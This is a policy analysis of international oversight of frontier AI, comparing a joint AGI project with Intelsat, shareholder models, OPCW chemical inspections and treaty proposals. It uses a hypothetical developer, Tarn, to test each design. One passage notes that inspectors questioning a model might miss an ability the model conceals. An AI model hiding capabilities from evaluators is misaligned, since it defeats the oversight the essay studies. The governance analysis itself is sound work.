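| American vote | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | Linked to use, at most 40% | 52% |
| Passing an important decision | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% in some cases after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
| Could the United States block it alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who does the technical work? | Comsat manages and hires contractors | Comsat manages until 1979, then Intelsat; both hire contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |

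### Shared control of the weights and computers

Forethought adds physical safeguards because voting rules would not stop the United States from seizing the data centres once they had produced AGI. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

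These measures are close to the "hostages" that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recommends, since a government that broke the agreement would lose access to equipment abroad. But splitting the weights mainly protects stored copies, because the project has to decrypt a model on the computers that run it. A government that had seized an American site could also try to disconnect the kill switch there. Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If one leader could, any of nine governments could halt the project, whether to prevent a disaster or to win an unrelated dispute.

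Like Intelsat's founders, the members would begin with an interim treaty and agree on permanent terms later, no later than 2045 or five years after developing AGI, whichever came first. This part of Intelsat's history may transfer least well, because other countries had become more important to the satellite system by the 1971 settlement, while the United States might need its partners much less five years after AGI than at the start. The founder-approval rule and the American vote would be safer if the first treaty made them permanent.

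### Why Washington might accept

The allies would bring money, researchers and, above all, chips. Forethought suggests that they first form a coalition and negotiate with Washington together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They could offer to guarantee the supply of chips or threaten to withhold the equipment needed to make them. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes machines for which the most advanced chip factories currently have no substitute.

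This gives the allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, though using it would be risky. Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and a chip embargo would hurt their own companies. Forethought concedes that many of the possible threats are far outside what governments would consider today. It thinks the threats would become more plausible if leaders expected AI to improve itself extremely quickly, but that American leaders probably will not expect this.

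### What would happen to the existing developers

Intelsat started before satellite communications had become a large private business, whereas a joint AI project would have to deal with companies that already have products, investors and hundreds of millions of users.

Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more AI developers. If Tarn won the contract, it would work on training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than it could otherwise afford, but the project would own the resulting models. Tarn could buy non-voting shares in the project. A rival that lost the contract could still sell smaller models, but it would need the project's permission to train any model above the threshold. Investors who had valued that rival as a future leader would probably lose a lot of money.

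*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead proposes absorbing the developers gradually. The United States, its allies and AI companies would form a public-private partnership, alongside an inspection agency and an agreement on chips. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a pilot computing centre and train one frontier model. If this went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale with each new generation of chips.

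In Belfield's plan, private companies could legally keep training frontier models but would find it increasingly hard to get the chips. Manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else. The partnership would use them for training, then pass them to licensed companies. Tarn could join the partnership, build smaller models, or adapt the partnership's models for its own customers. The plan would be easier to introduce than an outright ban, but it would work only while frontier training needed the latest chips.

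The third option, buying the companies, looks very expensive. Buying OpenAI alone could cost more than a trillion dollars, since it raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Belfield expected nationalising the leading companies at market prices to cost trillions, and taking them for less to meet strong legal and political opposition. Contracts avoid this cost, but they leave the best engineers employed by a company whose interests differ from the project's.

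### An allied partnership without allied votes

Belfield's partnership would give the allies less power than Forethought's project. He expects the United States to make the final decisions after informing or consulting its partners, because it would not risk deadlock or being outvoted. The computing centres would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security.

The allies could object, or withdraw their money and cooperation. This would matter most while the partnership was still buying chips and raising funds. After a successful training run, an ally that left would have no computers to switch off and no part of the weights to withhold. Belfield compares the partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led combat aircraft programme in which partner countries share costs and contracts but have limited access to the technology. The partners get a useful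 aircraft, but little control over how the United States uses its own.

Belfield ranks the allied partnership against a purely private project and one run by the US government alone. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The advantages in safety and preventing misuse depend on the allies being able to refuse something, which his decision rules make difficult.

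### Foreign shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to keep AI development in private companies and open their ownership to investors worldwide, an approach he calls open global investment. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments would buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The home state would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the home state broke its promise.

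Bostrom argues that this approach relies on property law, which is much better tested than any new international body, and needs only modest changes to the present system. It would also let more of the world share the profits. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned by the American public would exclude most of the world. Bostrom estimates that share ownership, though also very unequal, is somewhat less so.

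Foreign investors already own parts of American developers. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's November funding round, and Nairametrics reports that the Saudi company Humain became a significant minority shareholder in xAI. Their shares do not give them the right to inspect a model or stop a training run.

Even widely held voting shares may give outsiders little control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If the public held 900 ordinary shares and the founders held ten special ones, the public would own almost 99% of the company but cast only 8% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but founders would have to agree to give up control.

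Shareholders' interests can also conflict with the public's. A government that owned part of Tarn would lose money if it delayed a profitable model, while the benefits of the delay would go to people everywhere. Shareholders also could not have voted to override the June export controls, which applied to Anthropic's models regardless of who owned the company.

### The proposed American stake in OpenAI

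The US government may itself become a shareholder. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested giving it 5% of the company. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, valued the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation. At the November valuation, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion. Altman suggested that other leading American developers would contribute equal stakes to a public fund.

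This was still only a possibility in the autumn. When TIME asked President Trump whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Creating the fund would probably require an act of Congress.

A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but very little control. It could also make international oversight harder. If a European recall cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the American fund would lose more than $6 billion, and Washington would have another reason to retaliate. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also notes that regulatory conflicts could arise, since the government would be supervising a company it partly owned.

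The US government's "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel is a better model for oversight. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains that this share gives the government a veto over certain decisions, such as plant closures, without ordinary ownership. By contrast, the government's roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel came with no board seat. A group of states could hold a golden share in Tarn that let them veto the release of a model's weights or a move to another country. The states would have no profits to protect, and Tarn's investors would keep their shares. But the courts of Tarn's home state would have to enforce the veto, so that state's government would still need to agree.

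### Monopoly, leaks and delay

A single project could concentrate enormous power, because whoever controlled it would control the most capable AI, and no competitor could expose its mistakes or offer an alternative. Forethought accepts this danger and the likely loss of innovation, but argues that competing companies have less time for safety. It also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than one country to become a dictatorship, because each member would demand protection from the others. Belfield adds that very few companies can afford frontier training.

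Going from four or five developers to one would still remove most of the remaining competition. The coalition argument is also weaker if one member can make most decisions alone. An American president who wanted to misuse the project would have much of the necessary authority from the start. The case for a monopoly would be stronger if decisions to begin or resume a dangerous training run also needed the support of six founders.

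Including more countries would create more opportunities for spies. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb programme to the Soviet Union. Belfield responds that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that private companies are also hard to secure. He wrote in 2024 that none had reached the third level on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal groups but not the most capable states.

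A government-backed project might therefore be more secure than today's laboratories, even with several countries involved. But strict security would mean vetting staff, restricting their travel and making some of them work in windowless rooms, which could drive away researchers the project needs. Data centres spread across several countries, as in Forethought's plan, would also be harder to protect than data centres concentrated in the United States, as in Belfield's.

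The project might also start too late. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, since the first international agreement came only two years after the American law. Forethought attributes this speed to American urgency, the small number of negotiators and the decision to leave difficult questions for later. But Intelsat took another five years to reach global coverage, and AI developers release several generations of models in two years. No established satellite companies had to give up their business, whereas any AI developer that expected to lose the contract would have good reason to lobby against the treaty.

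The much larger training runs in Forethought's proposal could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Forethought accepts this risk in exchange for greater control over when to stop, which makes sense only if the members are willing to stop. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the project would be under pressure to show results. The members could reduce this pressure by giving an inspectorate with its own budget and no share in the profits the power to pause the project.

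## International inspectors in private chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into privately owned factories, including American ones, to check that nobody is turning industrial chemicals into weapons. It has its own budget and no stake in the industry it inspects. Its inspectors work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and which all but four states have joined. Of the treaties in force, the convention is the closest to what states would need to send inspectors into an AI laboratory.

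### From the treaty to the factory

The Convention applies to companies through national law, and each member appoints a national authority to deal with the OPCW. In Britain, the law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 and the authority is a small office in the energy department. If a British company keeps poor records or bars the inspectors, it breaks the act and British prosecutors can take it to court, but the OPCW itself can't fine anyone.

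A slow legislature can delay inspections. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. In July 1999 the government proposed detailed rules on samples, records and inspections in the Federal Register (*Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, 1999). Inspectors did not begin visiting American industrial plants until 2000.

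Every member must send annual declarations to the OPCW, according to the organisation's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). They cover what the country's plants did last year and what some of them expect to do next year. The British authority collects this information from about 350 organisations, as reported in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The authority reports past activity within 90 days of the end of the year, and planned work with the less dangerous listed chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins. An AI treaty could require similar declarations of completed and planned training runs.

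The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and for ordinary business. It also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapon ingredients. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) gives the thresholds and time limits:

| Category | Example | When a site is open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
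|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any declared production | 24 hours before landing in the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before reaching the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before reaching the site | 24 hours |
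| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before reaching the site | 24 hours |

The schedules determine who must declare what, but the ban is wider. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if somebody makes or keeps it for a prohibited purpose, even if it is not on a schedule. A company that invented a new nerve agent for use in war would still break the law, whereas an AI developer that stays just under a compute threshold may have no duty at all. The breadth of the ban matters because the schedules change slowly. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but Schedule 1 did not include chemicals of this family until June 2020.

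### A visit to an ink factory

Suppose a factory in northern England uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink, which is above the 10-tonne threshold for this chemical. The OPCW selects sites with an algorithm that weighs the time since a plant's last inspection and the risk suggested by its declarations. When the factory is selected, the OPCW notifies the British authority, which telephones the managers at once. The managers have at least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive.

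The team usually has two to four inspectors. At the airport, British officials check their passports, their signed mandate and their equipment, which must match a list approved in advance. The inspectors have the same privileges and immunities as diplomats, as India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention explains in its guide for escorts. A British escort team, typically two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, takes them to the factory within 12 hours of landing and stays throughout. The escorts help the inspectors see what they are entitled to see and make sure they ask for nothing more.

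The managers begin with a briefing of up to three hours and a map of the site. The inspectors may then tour the site before they propose a plan, which all three parties discuss and agree on. On a routine visit like this one, the perimeter is that of the declared site, so the parties only have to decide which buildings to see and in what order.

Inside the plant, inspectors can ask to see production lines, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and disused plants. They also tend to ask for the first-aid room, presumably because a factory secretly making mustard gas would stock unusual medical supplies. They don't operate equipment, but they can watch staff operate it.

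The factory may have secrets that have nothing to do with thiodiglycol, such as the recipe for a new pigment. Managed access lets the company hide them while still proving that it complies. Staff can cover the pigment machinery with a sheet, log off the computers that control it, or let only one inspector into the room. They can also offer "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose one filing cabinet out of many and see only that one, if necessary with unrelated secrets removed. The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because a company that covers everything looks guilty. The company must also show by some other means that whatever it hides does not involve anything illegal.

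The inspectors then go through three years of records. They add up what the factory bought, used, sold and lost as waste, and compare the result with its declarations, much as Euratom's inspectors do with uranium.

Some inspections also include sampling, which usually adds two members to the team. Factory staff draw the sample while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors test it on site if they can. If no suitable laboratory is available on or off the site, the sample may go to an OPCW-designated one.

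Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors write a preliminary report and show the managers a draft. The managers can point out errors or sensitive details, and must agree on how confidential the report will be. Before the team leaves, the escorts check that it has erased its computers' hard drives and is taking no documents without the factory's consent. A final report usually follows within two weeks.

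Small mistakes, such as an outdated company name, are common and only need correcting in the next declaration. An undeclared production line is more serious, and the company and the British authority have to submit corrected figures. The worst result is an "uncertainty", meaning the inspectors could not account for the chemicals or rule out a banned one, because records were missing or somebody kept the inspectors out of a building. Britain could then prosecute the company. Every other member state would also have reason to suspect Britain of breaking the treaty, so the British government has a reason to want the inspection to succeed.

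According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development*, the treaty's annex on confidential information has the same legal force as its main articles. Inspectors may ask only for information that they need, and the OPCW may show it only to staff who need it. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure is a crime. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability if its staff leak a secret, so a chemical company would have to pursue the individual, who might be immune. A steelmaker could sue the High Authority for such a leak.

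### How many inspections, and who pays for them

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). It cut the number of planned inspections from 241 a year to 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed a budget that would restore the number to 241 in 2027.

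These inspections are spread very thinly across the world's chemical industry. Britain received only three industrial inspections in 2025, all at plants making unlisted organic chemicals. Sixty-six British organisations declared such production that year, so at that rate each would be inspected about once every 22 years. Frontier AI would be much easier to cover. If there were ten developers in the world, inspectors making 200 visits a year could visit each one about every two and a half weeks.

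The OPCW depends on its members for money, and its largest contributor, the United States, has fallen behind on its payments. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November that a quarter of the organisation's €83 million annual budget was missing. By October, the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for 2026, according to an American weapons expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid €13.6 million is about two-thirds of the gap.

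Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December while the organisation revised its plans for 2027, so the return to 241 inspections looks doubtful. Washington's nonpayment, whatever the reason, amounts to a form of dominance, because one government can weaken inspections everywhere without objecting to any of them. An AI inspectorate could avoid this danger with a levy like the High Authority's, charged on developers or on AI chip sales.

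The OPCW also has trouble keeping experienced people. Its inspectors may normally serve no more than seven years, which makes it hard to maintain the right mix of specialists. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) credits this with a noticeable improvement. Fixed terms discourage inspectors from becoming too comfortable with the companies they inspect. But AI inspectors would have rarer skills and much better-paid alternatives, so an AI inspectorate would find it very hard to replace good inspectors who had to leave.

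### Why American chemical companies wanted the treaty

American chemical companies helped design the system. Their representatives advised the negotiators, and some firms opened plants for trial inspections before governments had finished the treaty. The trials let them see what a foreign inspector could learn by walking through a plant, and press for rules that would protect their trade secrets. By the time the Senate voted in April 1997, the industry's main lobby, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was campaigning for ratification.

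The association had a commercial reason to support the treaty. The treaty restricts trade with non-members, and from April 2000 it barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, a German customer would have had to stop buying these chemicals from American suppliers, and might have moved the rest of its orders elsewhere too. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

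This estimate came from a lobby that wanted a particular result, and the amount was only about 1% of American chemical exports. But a small benefit was enough, because the treaty required so little of companies. Most visits would be short and rare, and companies would not have to give up any product they wanted to sell. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

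### What the United States held back

The approval came with conditions, and Congress added to them in the implementing law of 1998.

The most important of these lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The treaty gives members no such right, and the UK government tells British companies that members cannot refuse an inspection or sampling.

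American law also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. Inspectors can still have a sample tested at an OPCW-designated laboratory in the United States, but other countries would then have to trust an American laboratory's findings about an American plant.

If the owner of a plant does not consent to an inspection, the US government must get a warrant. A routine visit to a declared site requires an administrative warrant, which is fairly easy to obtain. An inspection based on another country's accusation requires a criminal search warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause. The treaty allows this because it lets a government take account of its constitution's rules on searches. The warrant requirement could cause delay, but it is much easier to defend than the president's right to refuse an inspection.

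The United States would probably demand similar terms in any AI treaty. A right to refuse inspections would do far more damage there than in the chemical weapons treaty, because military and commercial AI models overlap, so a president could honestly cite national security to refuse almost any visit to a frontier laboratory. Other governments could claim the same right for their own developers.

The nuclear powers have an even easier arrangement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have no such duty, but each has made a "voluntary offer", a list of civil sites open to the agency, and can remove sites from it. The IAEA chooses which listed sites to inspect, usually only a few. President Johnson announced the American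 offer in 1967, partly because West Germany and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and spare American ones.

A powerful state that voluntarily offers some sites for inspection gets used to having inspectors around, which may make stricter rules easier to accept later. But these inspections reveal little about what the state does at its other sites. If an AI treaty copied this model, the United States and China would choose which laboratories to show, while countries without a frontier developer would accept full inspection.

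### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To reach hidden ones, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The treaty rules, reproduced in the US government's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, require the OPCW to give 12 hours' notice and send only specially designated inspectors. The inspectors may stay for up to 84 hours and work around the clock.

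The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 governments, can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote against it. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, whereas the High Authority could act in the coal crisis only if governments agreed.

The accused country can still delay the inspection. The requesting country draws a perimeter around the suspect site, but the accused country can propose a different one and negotiate. It can keep the inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they land, though they can monitor the exits in the meantime. Including the 12 hours' notice, it has up to five days before they enter. Once they are inside, it can use managed access to protect military secrets as well as commercial ones.

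No country had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect.

Syria is strong evidence against the explanation that countries don't cheat because any neighbour could send in inspectors. It joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW later found that its armed forces had gone on using chemical weapons. Since President Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities have discovered large quantities of lethal weapons that his government never declared. The OPCW's former head, Uzumcu (2024), says that a challenge inspection would normally have been the right response, but "no member country was willing to do it".

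Another explanation is that the political risks are too high. A government must support its request with evidence, which may expose its spies. If the accused country cleans the site in time, the inspectors find nothing and the accuser looks reckless. The accused country may also demand an inspection in return. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers a request after an attack on the town of Douma that killed about 43 people, and calls such a request "uncharted territory".

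Governments have also used a gentler alternative, asking the OPCW for ad hoc missions in countries including Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain, usually when the host wanted help with an attack or threat on its own soil. These missions are useful for identifying a poison, but a government hiding a factory has no reason to request one.

Practical obstacles would also hinder inspectors. In May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW which airports its inspectors should use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. An inspector could spend much of the 12 hours waiting for a visa. But these gaps seem to result from the mechanism's disuse more than they cause it, since governments would have less excuse for them if they expected a request.

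The political risks seem to explain most of the record, and they would be just as serious in AI. A British government that suspected an American developer of hiding a dangerous model would have to accuse its closest ally and risk its institute's access to other American models. The OPCW's director-general reminded members in OPCW (2025) that its staff can't open an investigation themselves, so a government has to request one. An AI treaty should let its inspectorate open investigations, so that no government has to make the accusation.

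### From chemical tanks to model weights

Much of the routine procedure would suit an AI laboratory. Tarn could declare its training runs each year and receive a small team with a government escort. Its engineers could operate the model while the inspectors chose the questions. The inspectors could then erase their computers and leave without a copy of anything.

Random selective access would also work for records. Suppose Tarn has declared 400 training runs and falsified the logs of eight. If the inspectors choose 50 runs at random and check them in full, they have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of the eight. Tarn would keep the details of the other 350 runs secret. But this method would not detect runs that Tarn left off the declared list.

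Managed access is harder to apply to the model itself. The ink factory could cover its pigment machinery because the pigment had nothing to do with mustard gas. At Tarn, the inspectors need to understand the model's weights and training methods, which are also the most valuable secrets. The inspectors could question the model without seeing either, but they might then miss an ability that the model conceals or that only different prompts would bring out.

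Sampling poses a similar problem. A few grams of thiodiglycol are enough for a laboratory and worth almost nothing to a competitor, but a "sample" of a model would have to be the whole model. The American rule against sending samples abroad would therefore make more sense for AI than it does for chemicals. Tarn could keep the weights at home and let inspectors run their tests there, as long as the inspectors could confirm that it was the same model Tarn sold or used internally.

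The notice periods would have to change completely. Nobody can dismantle a chemical plant in 48 hours without leaving evidence, and chemists can often find traces of a nerve agent in cleaned equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Tarn could move it to another country in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, then delete the original. The logs might show the transfer, but Tarn's engineers control them. Inspectors would need equipment in place before any suspicion arose, which is one reason why proposals for AI treaties concentrate on data centres.

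Chemical inspectors also know what they are looking for. A laboratory that finds sarin in a sample has identified a banned weapon, wherever the sample came from. No test of an AI model is nearly as conclusive, and experts may disagree about whether a result indicates danger.

The interests of chemical companies and AI developers differ even more. Ink manufacturers have no interest in selling mustard gas, so the chemical industry could support a ban on weapons and lose almost nothing. A limit on training more capable models would restrict the product that frontier developers most want to sell. Developers might accept visits like those to the ink factory, but protecting $600 million a year in exports would not persuade them to accept the limit.

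## Treaty proposals for frontier AI

No treaty limits what a frontier developer may train, and no international inspector has the right to enter its data centres. Researchers have designed treaties that would change this, and in September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries asked United Nations members to explore a common oversight institution. The designs differ mainly in who could order a developer to stop and what other countries could do if the developer's home state refused to enforce the order.

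### Certifying the regulator instead of the company

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify every state whose regulation of AI met common minimum standards, an approach it calls jurisdictional certification. The organization would assess national regulators, whereas OPCW inspectors visit factories themselves. National regulators would apply the standards and deal with the companies.

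Similar arrangements exist in aviation, shipping and banking. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that do not meet them. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky, which gives a listed government good reason to fix its laws.

Members would put pressure on uncertified states through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and could also stop selling it AI chips. A state might have to enforce these bans to be certified itself, so Portugal, for example, would risk its own certificate if it kept importing the banned goods. Trager and colleagues argue that governments, which normally have to coordinate to impose sanctions, would have to coordinate to avoid imposing these.

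States with frontier developers could keep foreign officials away from their companies' secrets. Those with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, so a country such as Kenya could join without first building a large agency.

### Tarn moves to an uncertified state

Suppose Tarn's home state and 40 others have joined. Tarn starts a large training run under a national licence, and early tests suggest the model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The national regulator can order Tarn to stop, but the International AI Organization can't, because it certifies states and has no authority over companies.

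If the regulator does nothing, the organisation can withdraw the home state's certificate. Other members then block Tarn's model, along with any other goods that depend on AI from that state. A carmaker that used Tarn's model to design its brakes would lose export markets, even though it had never trained a model. The penalty is crude, but it would turn the country's exporters against Tarn, and the government would probably listen to them sooner than to foreign diplomats.

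Suppose the regulator does its job, and Tarn moves to an uncertified state. It can copy its model there in minutes, but it can't easily bring its chips, because its old home state can forbid their export. If the other members also restrict chip sales, Tarn can run its current model in its new home but will struggle to train a better one. Officially, it also loses most of its customers. It might still sell to carmakers through intermediaries, because a customs officer who examines a brake can't tell which model helped to design it. Members would have to rely on company records and informers to detect these sales.

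Certification therefore works fairly well against a developer that relocates, as long as the states outside the system are small and have few chips. It would work badly if the uncertified state were the United States, because members would have to give up the leading American models and many other American goods. The rule against lax members would not help much, since it deters a single government from ignoring the ban only when the others want to keep it. If every member feared a trade war with Washington, they could easily agree to certify the United States on lenient terms.

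A home state could also protect Tarn without leaving. The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. If a government put Tarn's training run under its defence ministry, the organisation's standards would no longer apply.

### A network of institutes that could halt development

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would require strict oversight of any AI development above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

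Three kinds of audit would catch different failures. Tarn's model might be harmless in every test, but Tarn's computers might be so badly protected that a criminal could steal the weights and remove the safeguards. Or the model and the security might both be sound, but the chief executive could overrule the safety staff just before a launch.

Many of the institutes already exist and belong to the network that Britain now coordinates. The power to halt development would make them regulators, and they could lose some of the access to models that developers give them voluntarily.

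The voting rule for ordering a pause would be critical. If it required unanimity, the American institute could veto a pause on any American developer. A majority rule would let foreign officials halt an American company against Washington's wishes, and two-thirds of the US Senate seems very unlikely to approve a treaty that allowed this.

Even a valid order to pause would bind Tarn only through its home state's law. If that state refused to enforce the order, Tarn could keep training. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach allows the other parties to suspend their own obligations. This remedy suits a trade agreement, but here it would free developers in the other countries to train without oversight too. The treaty would need a different penalty, such as the trade and chip restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose.

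### Where to set the threshold

Scholefield and colleagues find that treaty proposals usually set lower compute thresholds than national laws do. Their examples include treaty drafts by Tolga Bilge and by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, a plan from the campaign group PauseAI, and a 2023 executive order from President Biden. For scale, Belfield puts the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

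| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1/20,000 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 1/200 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1/20 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Half |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Half |
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | Five times |

The lowest threshold, 10²¹ operations, would cover far more than frontier developers. A single high-end AI chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach it in about a month, so a university department could cross it by accident. The highest threshold would exclude a model trained with several times as much computation as GPT-4.

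Any fixed threshold will also go out of date, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Miotti and Wasil want the treaty's members to meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, think revisions might be necessary every couple of months. To avoid a delay like the one over Novichok agents, an AI treaty would have to let a technical committee change the threshold without every parliament having to ratify it.

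The institutes would also need a rule about who bears the burden of proof, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over it. The researcher Luca Righetti notes that if a model can't do a dangerous task in a test, it is probably safe in that respect, but answering biology questions well doesn't necessarily mean it can help a beginner build a weapon. He wants tests that would clearly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply positive evidence that a model is safe.

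Righetti's approach would let Tarn keep training while the institutes ran a long and expensive trial, whereas Miotti and Wasil's would make Tarn wait until it had convinced the institutes. Since no existing test can certify that a model is safe, who bears the burden of proof would probably decide most disputed cases.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Besides his allied partnership, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement to support it. He starts with national regulation. At first, companies would notify their government before a frontier training run. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval to begin. Regulators could also audit data centres and decide whether a company may release a model.

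Tarn's national regulator would again give the order to stop. The agency would harmonise the members' rules and monitor whether governments applied them, and in time it would try out its own data centre inspections. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA both promotes and inspects nuclear energy.

If the home state refused to stop Tarn, the agency could withdraw the state's certification. The Secure Chips Agreement would then bar the state from importing the most advanced AI chips. This penalty is narrower than the ban on AI-dependent goods in Trager and colleagues' plan, because it would not affect the carmaker's brakes. It should also be easier to enforce. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers.

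However, a chip ban takes effect slowly. If Tarn's training run had two months left, Tarn could finish it on the chips it already owned, and the ban would mainly hurt the next run. The threat of a ban might persuade a government not to refuse, but it would do little to stop one that had already decided to let a dangerous run continue.

Belfield also assumes that developers will keep needing huge concentrations of chips. He concedes that the case for his plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or companies learned to spread a training run across many sites.

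The agreement would be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design the leading AI chips. Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, would have to withhold them from its most important military supporter.

China, by contrast, already faces American limits on the chips it can buy, so the agreement would offer it better ones in exchange for accepting oversight. That offer may be losing value. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saw few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip on sale to China, because Chinese companies were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, but American chips will be a weaker incentive as they catch up.

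### What 20 countries asked for in September 2026

Governments have so far asked for much less than these designs. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement, which appears in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

The signatories call on companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

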